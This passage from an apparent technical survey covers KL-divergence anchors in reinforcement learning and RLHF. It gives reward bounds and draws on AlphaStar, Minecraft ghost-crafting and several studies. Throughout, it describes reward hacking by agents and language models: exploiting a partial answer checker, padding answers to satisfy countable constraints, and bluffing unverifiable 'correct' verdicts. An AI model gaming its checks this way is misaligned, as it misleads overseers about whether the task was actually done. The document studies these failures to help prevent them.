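If the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then ln Z = μ/β + σ²/2β². Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when β = σ/√(2K), where both terms equal σ√(K/2), so the gain is at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues use essentially this argument for the part of their scaling law that depends on K.

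A KL divergence of 0.5 nats thus allows the average reward to rise by at most one standard deviation, 2 nats by two, and 8 nats by four. The best policy reaches this limit exactly, because multiplying a Gaussian reward distribution by e^{r/β} raises its mean by σ²/β without changing its spread. This may explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly linearly with √KL, which Korbak and colleagues said their Bayesian account did not explain.

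*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to any reward whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's, and notes that no algorithm can exceed it. A win signal qualifies because it always lies between −1 and 1.

The same proof also bounds losses. If true reward is Gaussian under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ, then a policy K nats away has an average true reward at most σ√(2K) lower. This is the closest thing to a safety guarantee that the anchor offers, and it holds however badly the reward model errs. But it is weak at the distances policies reach in practice. At 8 nats, the average answer could be as bad as the worst one in 30,000 from the reference policy. At 250 nats, the distance of the summarization policy with the strange template, the limit is 22 standard deviations, which is too loose to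 rule out any loss of practical interest.

### Errors unrelated to quality

Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that arises when the proxy is the true reward plus random error unrelated to quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this effect to interpret the gap between the early slopes of its proxy and gold curves.

The formula for π* shows why this effect alone would not cause a decline. If r = v + e, where e is the error, the multiplier is the product of exp(v/β) and exp(e/β). When the error is independent of v among the reference policy's answers, the second factor is the same on average for good and bad answers, so it cancels out of the average of v. For a given β, the policy therefore gets exactly the same average true reward as if it had been trained on the true reward, and weakening the anchor never lowers that average.

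Errors in the proxy reward reduce the true reward gained at a given KL divergence, because the policy also moves toward answers that the proxy overrates. If the proxy and true rewards are jointly Gaussian, a policy optimized against the proxy to a KL divergence of K gains ρσ√(2K) of true reward, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. If ρ is 0.7, the policy gains 70% of what it would gain by optimizing the true reward directly to the same KL divergence.

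In the three-answer example, by contrast, the only error belongs to the worst answer, which is about as far from independence as possible.

### Heavy-tailed errors

These results also require Z to be finite. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Z is infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^{−at}. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference.

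Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy could assign 1% of its probability to answers with errors above 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. It could instead assign 0.001% to answers with errors above a million, which also adds more than 10 but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. As the errors used become rarer and larger, the KL divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero. If the probability of exceeding t were e^{−t} instead, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

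If true reward has light tails, it can hardly change at such small KL distances, so the policy gains a lot of proxy reward and almost no true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output that the reward model scores far too highly.

Emulator bugs can have a similar effect. Suppose the reference policy normally scores 10,000 in a game but triggers a million-point bug once in a million games. A policy that triggers the bug once in a hundred games has about double the average score, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues mention clipped Atari rewards as a way to remove heavy tails, but a bug that gives reward on every frame would still add up over a game.

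Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random tokens and chatbot text mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that, 1% of the time, wrote the best sequence found would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference policy and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

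They also prove a positive result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the anchor raises true reward without limit. Since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they suspect that the declines found by Gao and colleagues came from errors that depend on quality. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can undo the gain if their spread depends on quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is noisy only for answers of middling quality. Selecting for very high scores then favors middling answers with large positive errors, and the gain in true reward shrinks to zero.

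Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain RLHF's success. Their theorem proves that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but whether training reaches one depends on the algorithm.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence takes the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made each answer. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, C has become 840 times as likely, but its logarithm is only 6.7. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

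$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

As β falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 in the example, KL rises from 0.04 to 0.35 to 5.4, while chi-squared rises from 0.13 to 5.5 to 705. Penalizing chi-squared instead of KL would discourage C far more strongly.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a limit on chi-squared protects true reward when the proxy and true reward have a known correlation ρ under the reference policy. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under that policy, they show that

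$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In the example, ρ is 0.82. At β = 2, the formula guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.065, and it actually rises by 0.077. At β = 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula does not guarantee a gain, and true reward falls. The formula allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount on rare answers, because the penalty for reaching them grows fast enough to offset the harm.

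A developer has to know ρ, but people could estimate it by judging a sample of the reference policy's ordinary answers. The policy must also never do anything to which the reference policy assigns zero probability, which is a harder requirement.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. They prove that the KL term is too weak to prevent overfitting, and they change one line of the algorithm to add a chi-squared penalty. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how well the data cover one good policy, and poor coverage of other policies does less harm.

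The chi-squared penalty's practical advantage over KL looks modest so far. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37, the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. The standard deviation across the five KL runs was 0.27, so the difference could be due to chance. The chi-squared runs varied less.

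### Small divergences and large changes in behavior

A policy can behave very differently from its reference policy while staying close to it in KL divergence. Suppose the reference turns left or right at the start of a race with equal probability. A policy that always turns left and then copies the reference has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from it, even if the left turn leads to a lagoon and the right turn to the finish. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly warns that a small, well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

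Developers who measure KL divergence per action can miss a large total divergence on long tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated diabetes controller whose proxy reward included the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. In Dota 2, where each OpenAI Five hero makes about 20,000 decisions per game, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per decision would add up to 2 nats, enough to shift the mean of a Gaussian reward by two standard deviations.

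Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, this is equivalent to the usual penalty, which compares replies. They expect the two penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

The reference policy may also give too much probability to bad answers. In the three-answer example, suppose the reference had written C 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, with the difference taken from B. True reward would start at 0.44 and fall to 0.14 at β = 2, the setting that helped with the original reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) raises this problem for references that learn by imitating a trusted person. An imitator that is unsure what the person would do may give some probability to things the person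 would never do, which lowers the KL penalty for doing them. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that gives low probability to anything the person might never do. But such an imitator can rule out every option, so the system has to ask for help.

### Unhackable rewards and when to stop

Designers might not need an anchor if raising the proxy could never lower the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

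Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1 under the true reward. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, switching from one set of rooms to another can't raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

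The result also applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations of one of its members. The policies within K nats of a typical reference policy form such a set, so a KL limit can reduce the possible damage but can't make a proxy unhackable. A proxy that differs from the true reward only by potential-based shaping is unhackable because it preserves the ranking of policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies that expose the disagreement. If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there are always unhackable pairs that rank policies differently.

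*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy reward often raises the true reward at first. Each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, training from inside the solid initially raises both. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

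This suggests a rule for stopping. Suppose the two directions are at most θ apart. A step at angle φ to the proxy's direction can't lower the true reward if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is at least sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's rate of improvement as a share of its maximum, training should stop when this share falls below sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy improves at less than half its maximum rate.

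Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could decrease.

### Where the assumptions hold

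The table applies each result to a board game with a reward for winning, a game or simulation with a programmed score, and RLHF with a frozen reward model.

| Result | Key assumption | Board game | Emulator or simulator | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the best policy | Fixed reward, perfect training | No in self-play, because the opponent changes | Fixed reward, imperfect training | Fixed reward, imperfect training |
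| A weaker anchor never lowers true reward | The proxy is the true reward | Yes, if designers only want wins | Only if the score matches the intent and no bug pays | No |
| σ√(2K) limit | No heavy tails | Yes | Doubtful where a bug pays a jackpot | Roughly, in the reward models tested |
| Shortfall without decline | Error independent of quality | Yes, since there is no error | No, because bugs and loopholes reward particular behavior | No, judging by the falls in gold score |
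| Chi-squared guarantee | Known correlation, no behavior new to the reference | Correlation is 1, so no penalty is needed | Fails if the reference can never trigger the bug | People can estimate the correlation |
| Safe stopping rule | Known limit on the angle | Angle is zero, so never stop | Unknown until someone finds the loophole | People could estimate it, but the calculation is impractical for text |

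The board-game column is favorable mainly because the reward is what the designers want. Light tails and a small set of legal moves help less, since a bounded reward for the wrong thing would still train the program toward the wrong goal. A reward can miss the designers' intent when it is learned from people, but also when they program the score themselves. CoastRunners' score involved no reward model, but it fails the second row of the table, as RLHF does.

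The theory also gives no reason to use an anchor as protection against a bad reward when a program trains on wins. AlphaStar's anchor had a different purpose, which was to keep human strategies in use.

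## Experiments on the KL anchor in game agents and language models

A KL anchor can guide exploration, prevent a policy from forgetting useful skills, keep training updates small, or limit exploitation of a flawed reward. In two large game projects, agents learned far less without the anchor, but neither project tested whether it prevented exploits. RLHF developers added the anchor partly to prevent exploits, but the best-known test found that it worked no better than stopping training early.

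### AlphaStar's anchor to human play

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games of StarCraft II. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues say they used human data to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. AlphaStar chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so trying actions at random would almost never produce a working strategy.

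They measured how much the human data helped by adding one use of it at a time to a simplified version of training, with one map and one of the game's three races.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL anchor | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

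For comparison, the game's own "very easy" computer player rated 418. Reinforcement learning improved on imitation by only 84 points without the anchor and by 464 with it. The anchor seems to have kept human strategies available long enough for AlphaStar to improve on them, since merely holding the agent to human play would have left its rating near the 936 it reached by imitation.

This experiment measured playing strength, and since the main reward was for winning, there was little for the agent to exploit. But AlphaStar's interface did let it select groups of units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can. Vinyals and colleagues say that the agent did not seem to exploit this "because of the human prior", citing a professional player on their team. The human prior included the starting weights and the strategy rewards as well as the anchor, and they did not test which of these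 mattered.

### An anchor against forgetting in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. They first trained a network, which they call the foundation model, to predict players' actions from about 70,000 hours of online video. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled people more than twenty. The agent earned reward for each item it obtained along the way, such as logs, a crafting table, a stone pickaxe and iron.

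Reinforcement learning agents often explore with an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping their actions random. This works badly in Minecraft, where even an agent facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. If it pressed the button with probability one half at each step, it would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts. Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, the penalty makes it act like a human player instead of pressing buttons at random.

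They also wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, where training on one skill erases others. The foundation model had been trained on videos of people smelting iron in furnaces but had never got far enough to do so itself. While the agent is learning to chop wood, it gets no reward for its knowledge of furnaces, so training may overwrite that knowledge before it becomes useful.

The researchers found that a strong KL penalty stopped the agent from optimizing its reward properly, while a weak one failed to protect its skills. They therefore started with a coefficient of 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. They wanted to protect the agent's skills early on and eventually let it maximize its reward, however far it departed from human play. After roughly 4,000 rounds, the coefficient had fallen to about 0.027, which left a weak penalty in place.

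The table shows the results. The early-game model is the foundation model after further training on videos of the first few minutes of new games.

| Starting policy | Anchor | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost nothing, not even logs reliably |
| Foundation model | Yes | Items up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | Every item, including a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
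| Early-game model | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, compared with 57% for people who had the same goal and time limit. Without the anchor, the same starting model stopped improving after 100,000 of well over a million games. It could still obtain only the four items it could obtain before reinforcement learning.

The comparison does not fully isolate the anchor's effect, because the agents with and without it also had different learning rates. At the usual rate, the agent without an anchor did not even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues tried five rates and reported results for the best one, which was about a seventh of the usual rate. They suspect that the anchor had also been preventing overly large updates early in training, before the value network had learned anything. Each result comes from a single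 training run, but the gap between four basic items and a diamond pickaxe is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Ghost-crafting

The Minecraft project also produced an exploit. When a player clicks on an item in the recipe book to craft it, the game places the ingredients in a crafting grid. If the player closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory anyway. The player uses up no materials and cannot use the item, and the game does not count it as crafted, but the code that computed the agent's reward counted it as obtained.

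Dharna and colleagues report that an agent trained from the foundation model learned to collect the one-point reward for a crafting table without making a real one, which they call ghost-crafting. This kept the agent from progressing to better tools, since a player needs a real table to make a wooden pickaxe. The reward function rewarded only one crafting table, so the agent could not farm ghost tables as the Pokémon agent had farmed healing.

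Agents that started from the early-game model did not do this. The researchers think this model was more strongly inclined to craft things properly, because its extra training videos repeatedly showed people doing so. It also had more points to lose, because a ghost table earns 1 point, but an agent that can use a real table may go on to earn 1 point for a wooden pickaxe, 1 for a stone pickaxe and 4 for an iron pickaxe. An agent that almost never gets that far gains little by giving up the point for a ghost table.

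The agent that learned ghost-crafting probably had a KL anchor. The training settings listed by Baker and colleagues include the anchor for every run from a pretrained model except the one that tested its removal. But the agent that Dharna and colleagues describe may come from a different run, because it failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. The published agent that Baker and colleagues trained from the foundation model mined iron ore, which requires a real stone pickaxe. Dharna and colleagues do not mention the anchor in their account, and Baker and colleagues do not mention ghost-crafting in their account of reinforcement learning.

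(The published agent did obtain furnaces and then fail to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues suggest that the foundation model was too unlikely to try smelting. A ghost furnace would have produced the same pattern, although neither paper proposes this.)

If the agent was anchored, the case shows that an anchor gives little protection against an exploit made of ordinary actions. People constantly open the recipe book, click on items and close the inventory. Only the timing is unusual, and the agent needs to change only a few of the 12,000 actions in a game. The two starting models probably had equally strong anchors, so the difference in behavior more likely came from the skills each model already had. A stronger penalty might have delayed ghost-crafting, but Baker and colleagues had found that strong penalties also interfered with learning the task.

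### Why RLHF added the penalty, and the order of the divergence

RLHF developers added the KL penalty partly to limit exploitation of the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy where the reward model was valid, and the InstructGPT team wanted to limit overoptimization. Limiting exploitation was not a stated purpose of the anchor in AlphaStar or Minecraft.

In practice, RLHF developers usually subtract the following amount from the reward for each reply:

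$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

A reply loses 0.69β of reward if it has become twice as likely as it was under the reference policy, and gains 0.69β if it has become half as likely. The average penalty over replies sampled from the policy π is β times KL(π‖π_ref). This order of the arguments is convenient because training already samples replies from π.

The Minecraft penalty used the opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π). The table shows the KL divergence in nats for each order when training changes the probability of an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time.

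| New probability of the action | KL(π‖π_ref), as in RLHF | KL(π_ref‖π), as in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| 0.0001% | 0.010 | 0.082 |

As a rare skill disappears, the penalty for losing it hardly grows under the RLHF order but keeps growing under the Minecraft order, which suits an agent that may need to smelt iron later. However, the Minecraft order penalizes less when a rare action becomes common, so it is less suited to preventing something like ghost-crafting.

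Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar minimized the divergence "between the supervised and current policy", but they do not specify which policy comes first. They also call the method distillation toward an imitation policy. Distillation usually puts the fixed policy first, as in the Minecraft work, and that order would fit their aim of keeping many human strategies in use.

These penalties also differ in what they compare. The Minecraft penalty compares next-action probabilities in situations the agent reaches. An agent that never obtains iron ore receives no direct penalty for forgetting what to do with it. The anchor can still help because the same network weights handle many situations, so keeping behavior steady in the situations the agent reaches may preserve skills it needs elsewhere.

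### A test of the penalty against a gold model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty in RLHF improves quality or just limits how far the policy moves. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size at several penalty strengths. As in their other experiments, they used a larger gold model in place of human judgment.

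At a given KL distance from the starting policy, policies had about the same gold score whether or not they had trained with a KL penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping.

For example, suppose an unpenalized policy's gold score peaks at 55 nats and then declines. If a penalty makes the policy settle at 30 nats, it will have the same gold score as the unpenalized policy had at 30 nats, so the developer could have stopped the unpenalized run there instead. A penalty is still convenient because a run that settles at 30 nats will not deteriorate if left running. But choosing the penalty strength requires much the same knowledge as choosing when to stop.

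The penalized policies scored higher on the reward model at each distance, but their gold scores were no higher. A developer who looked only at the reward model would have thought that the penalty had improved the answers. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues turned it off for the rest of their reinforcement learning experiments. Their well-known curves of rising and falling quality therefore describe policies trained without an explicit KL anchor.

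The researchers saw some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. They mostly used default settings and tested the penalty with only one size of policy and reward model. With other settings, the penalty might improve quality at a given KL distance.

The training algorithm in all of these runs, PPO, also restrained the policy by discouraging each update from moving it far from a recent version of itself. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move, because small steps can add up. It still made the distance from the starting policy grow much more slowly, and Gao and colleagues observed that it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

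The result looks very different from the one in Minecraft, where removing the anchor ruined the agent. One likely reason is that a reward model scores every reply, so a language model gets useful feedback from the start. It does not have to preserve an unused skill through thousands of updates before that skill earns any reward. Gao and colleagues also measured only the gold score on ordinary instructions, so their test would have missed any loss of abilities that those instructions did not require.

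### Moving the reference policy during training

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) gives some evidence that the path a policy takes during training matters, not just its KL distance. The researchers used reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. The anchor then holds the policy close to where it was at the last reset, and each new reset lets the policy move further.

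In theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker anchor. With ideal training, each stage multiplies an answer's probability by e^{r/β}, apart from rescaling. After k stages the total factor is e^{kr/β}, the same as a single stage with penalty strength β/k. For example, four stages at β = 0.2 should produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.05.

The reward model's scores roughly followed this prediction. After 1,200 steps, the policy trained with resets scored in about the same range as policies trained without them, but its true reward was significantly higher than a single-stage policy's. The researchers conclude that the explanation must involve how training moves through the possible policies, because the best policy under each objective can't account for the difference.

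This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because the prediction concerned penalty strength rather than measured KL distance, but it does suggest that how developers apply an anchor can matter as well as how strong it is. Resets could also make problems worse. If a policy has already learned an exploit, a reset makes that exploit part of the reference, and the penalty no longer discourages it. Wolf and colleagues found a related problem when they continued training from an overoptimized policy: recovery was difficult even with a better reward model.

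### Dropping the anchor when a program checks answers

Many developers now train language models on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by running tests or checking a final answer. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that these developers often use little or no KL penalty. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a training recipe that removed the penalty. They reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may need to move far from its starting point.

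This is a good argument for a weak anchor when the reward is accurate. In that case, there is also no reward model that might overrate strange text, and developers can still keep updates small in other ways, such as PPO's limit on each step.

The case for dropping the KL anchor is weaker when forgetting and variety matter. A model trained only on mathematics gets no reward for staying good at conversation, but its users may still want that skill. The anchor also preserves variety in the model's answers, which a checker does not reward if it gives every correct solution the same score.

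Answer checkers also make mistakes, which a policy can exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that in this case a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty depends only on the policy and its reference, not on which accepted answers are correct. It can keep hacking rare only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the trained policy stays close to it.

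The definition of KL divergence gives exact limits on how often a policy can hack, given its distance from the reference policy and how often the reference hacks. If the reference hacks in 0.1% of its replies, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can hack in at most about 3.7%. If the reference hacks in 10% of replies, the limit at the same distance is about 26%. At 5 nats, a policy whose reference hacks in only 0.1% of replies could hack in about 80%.

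An anchor can offer more protection when correct answers earn as much reward as hacks. Suppose that the reference policy solves a problem correctly 20% of the time, fools the checker 2% of the time and otherwise fails. If the checker gives correct answers and hacks a reward of 1, the best anchored policy keeps them in the same ratio of ten to one. Hacks then rise to no more than about 9% of replies, however weak the penalty is. Without an anchor, a policy that always hacks earns as much as one that always solves the problem, so the objective favors neither.

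Real training may not reach the best policy, and it does not treat each problem separately. *Wrong the Same Way* studies training in which many prompts share one set of model weights. Hacking increased when the same kind of wrong answer could pass the checker on more prompts. This happened in three training setups, at every learning rate for which training converged. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model. A trick learned on one problem can therefore spread to others through the shared weights.

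## Experiments with language models rewarded by tests and answer checkers

Verifiable rewards give a language model something close to a game's win signal, with no reward model that might overrate a strange reply.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek chose verifiable rewards over neural reward models for reasoning tasks partly because its team had seen policies hack neural reward models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

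The team's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Karpathy says developers have to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

The reward still left out part of what the team wanted. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, but this did not lower its reward as long as the answer was right. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

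DeepSeek-R1 was also trained to give helpful answers to general questions, but no program could check these answers. The team instead trained a reward model on 66,000 comparisons from an earlier DeepSeek model. The team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward model's score rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse.

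This is useful evidence because one team used both kinds of reward in the same project, but it is not a controlled comparison. The two rewards covered different tasks, and the fall in programming results could partly reflect forgetting. The paper also does not describe a search for answers that fooled the checkers. The version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists "a reliable verifier" as one of the method's requirements, and later experiments show what can happen without one.

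### A checker that reads only part of the answer

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes an experiment that used a checker with a known flaw. A small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. Copying the hint therefore earned the same reward as solving the problem.

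Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the checker would reject. They then trained it on the checker's reward for 20 rounds. On new problems, the checker accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Hacks and correct answers earned equal reward, so the best policy under a KL anchor would have kept them in their original ratio, about one to one. Training instead ended with about 44 hacks for every correct answer. According to the paper's theory, one possible reason is that each update reinforces accepted answers in proportion to how often the model writes them, so hacks gain influence as they become more common. In simpler simulations, correctness rose when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they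 began as half.

A developer who watched only the training record would have seen nothing wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no alarm based on that record alone can detect such hacks. Suppose that every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in another, but the checker gives the same rewards in both. The model then receives the same updates and writes the same answers, so an alarm would go off equally often in both cases.

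Someone therefore has to supply outside information, for example by checking some accepted answers in full. The researchers used such audits to push the model away from known hacks without slowing the rise in accepted answers. The final model was correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

The researchers had taught this model to hack before the experiment began, so the result provides little evidence about how often models discover hacks on their own. The paper also cites a more natural case from Helff and colleagues (2026). Models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the checker tested only whether their answer gave those examples the right labels. After training, models often just listed each example's label.

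### How a checker's mistake differs from a reward model's

The two-digit checker, like an emulator with a bug, has a fault in its code. In both cases, the exploit works whenever the agent meets the right conditions, and a programmer who understands the fault can remove it. A reward model's mistakes are scattered across replies that nobody compared, so collecting more comparisons corrects only some of them.

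Exploiting a bug like the one in Q*bert, or an error in a reward model, can also bring far more reward than good behavior, while a pass-or-fail checker gives a hack no more reward than a correct answer. Training with such a checker therefore favors hacking mainly on problems that the model can't yet solve, or where the hack is easier to learn.

Most checkers also define their task less completely than the rules of chess define the game. The rules determine the result of any finished game, but a set of tests only samples what code should do. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a developer might test twenty of them. Code can pass all twenty tests and still fail on almost every other input.

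### Accurate checks that leave out the request

A checker can make no mistakes and still reward bad answers. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers, in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. A program can easily count the numbers but can't check whether the answer is good. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained a topic well when it received only the request, but with the five-number constraint it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

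The researchers trained three language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 95,000 such prompts. They trained two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made five configurations. The reward was the share of constraints that each answer met. Another language model rated how well the answers served the request, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows averages over all five configurations.

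| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Reward for constraints, with a likelihood bonus | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model passed the check only after training. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already passed, so the decline was not limited to constraints it had failed before training. Three public models in the OLMo 3 family also satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers after reinforcement learning. Their training included other tasks, so the cause is less certain.

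This is the same problem as in CoastRunners. The boat did hit its targets, and the answers did contain five numbers, but neither reward covered the main purpose of the task. The code already counts the numbers accurately, so correcting it would not help.

Yoon and colleagues also tried stronger KL penalties on the smallest model. The strongest kept answer quality at its original 3.98, but mostly because the model learned little. The share of constraints it satisfied rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

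The researchers' own remedy, in the last row of the table, uses the original model to estimate how likely an answer would be if the prompt contained only the request. An answer that ignores the request usually gets a low estimate. The researchers gave an answer a bonus if its estimate fell between the estimates for two of the original model's own answers, one written with the constraint and one without it. They gave no reward at all if the estimate was above the higher of the two.

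The upper limit matters because models can exploit the estimate too. When the researchers simply rewarded the smallest model more for likelier text, it learned to repeat itself. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The ratings come from a learned judge that may also have faults, but text such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4." is clearly bad.

### Verdicts that a test can't confirm

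Some tasks have one answer that an automated checker can confirm and another that it can't. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short programs contained a bug. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but no set of tests can fully confirm the answer "correct", because the program might fail on some other input.

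Suppose the reward pays b for saying "correct", without checking, and r for "buggy" with an input that works. If the model finds a working input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average, while a bluff always earns b. To a first approximation, honesty therefore survives training when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If the reward for either verdict is 1, the model receives 0.735 on average by looking for the bug and 1 by bluffing, so training favors bluffing. To reverse this, the reward for a successful attempt would have to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict.

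Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule with two code models, several versions of a logic task, and mathematics problems where the model could decline to answer. No run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsed. Some runs just below it also avoided collapse, because the model got better at the honest task during training, which raised p.

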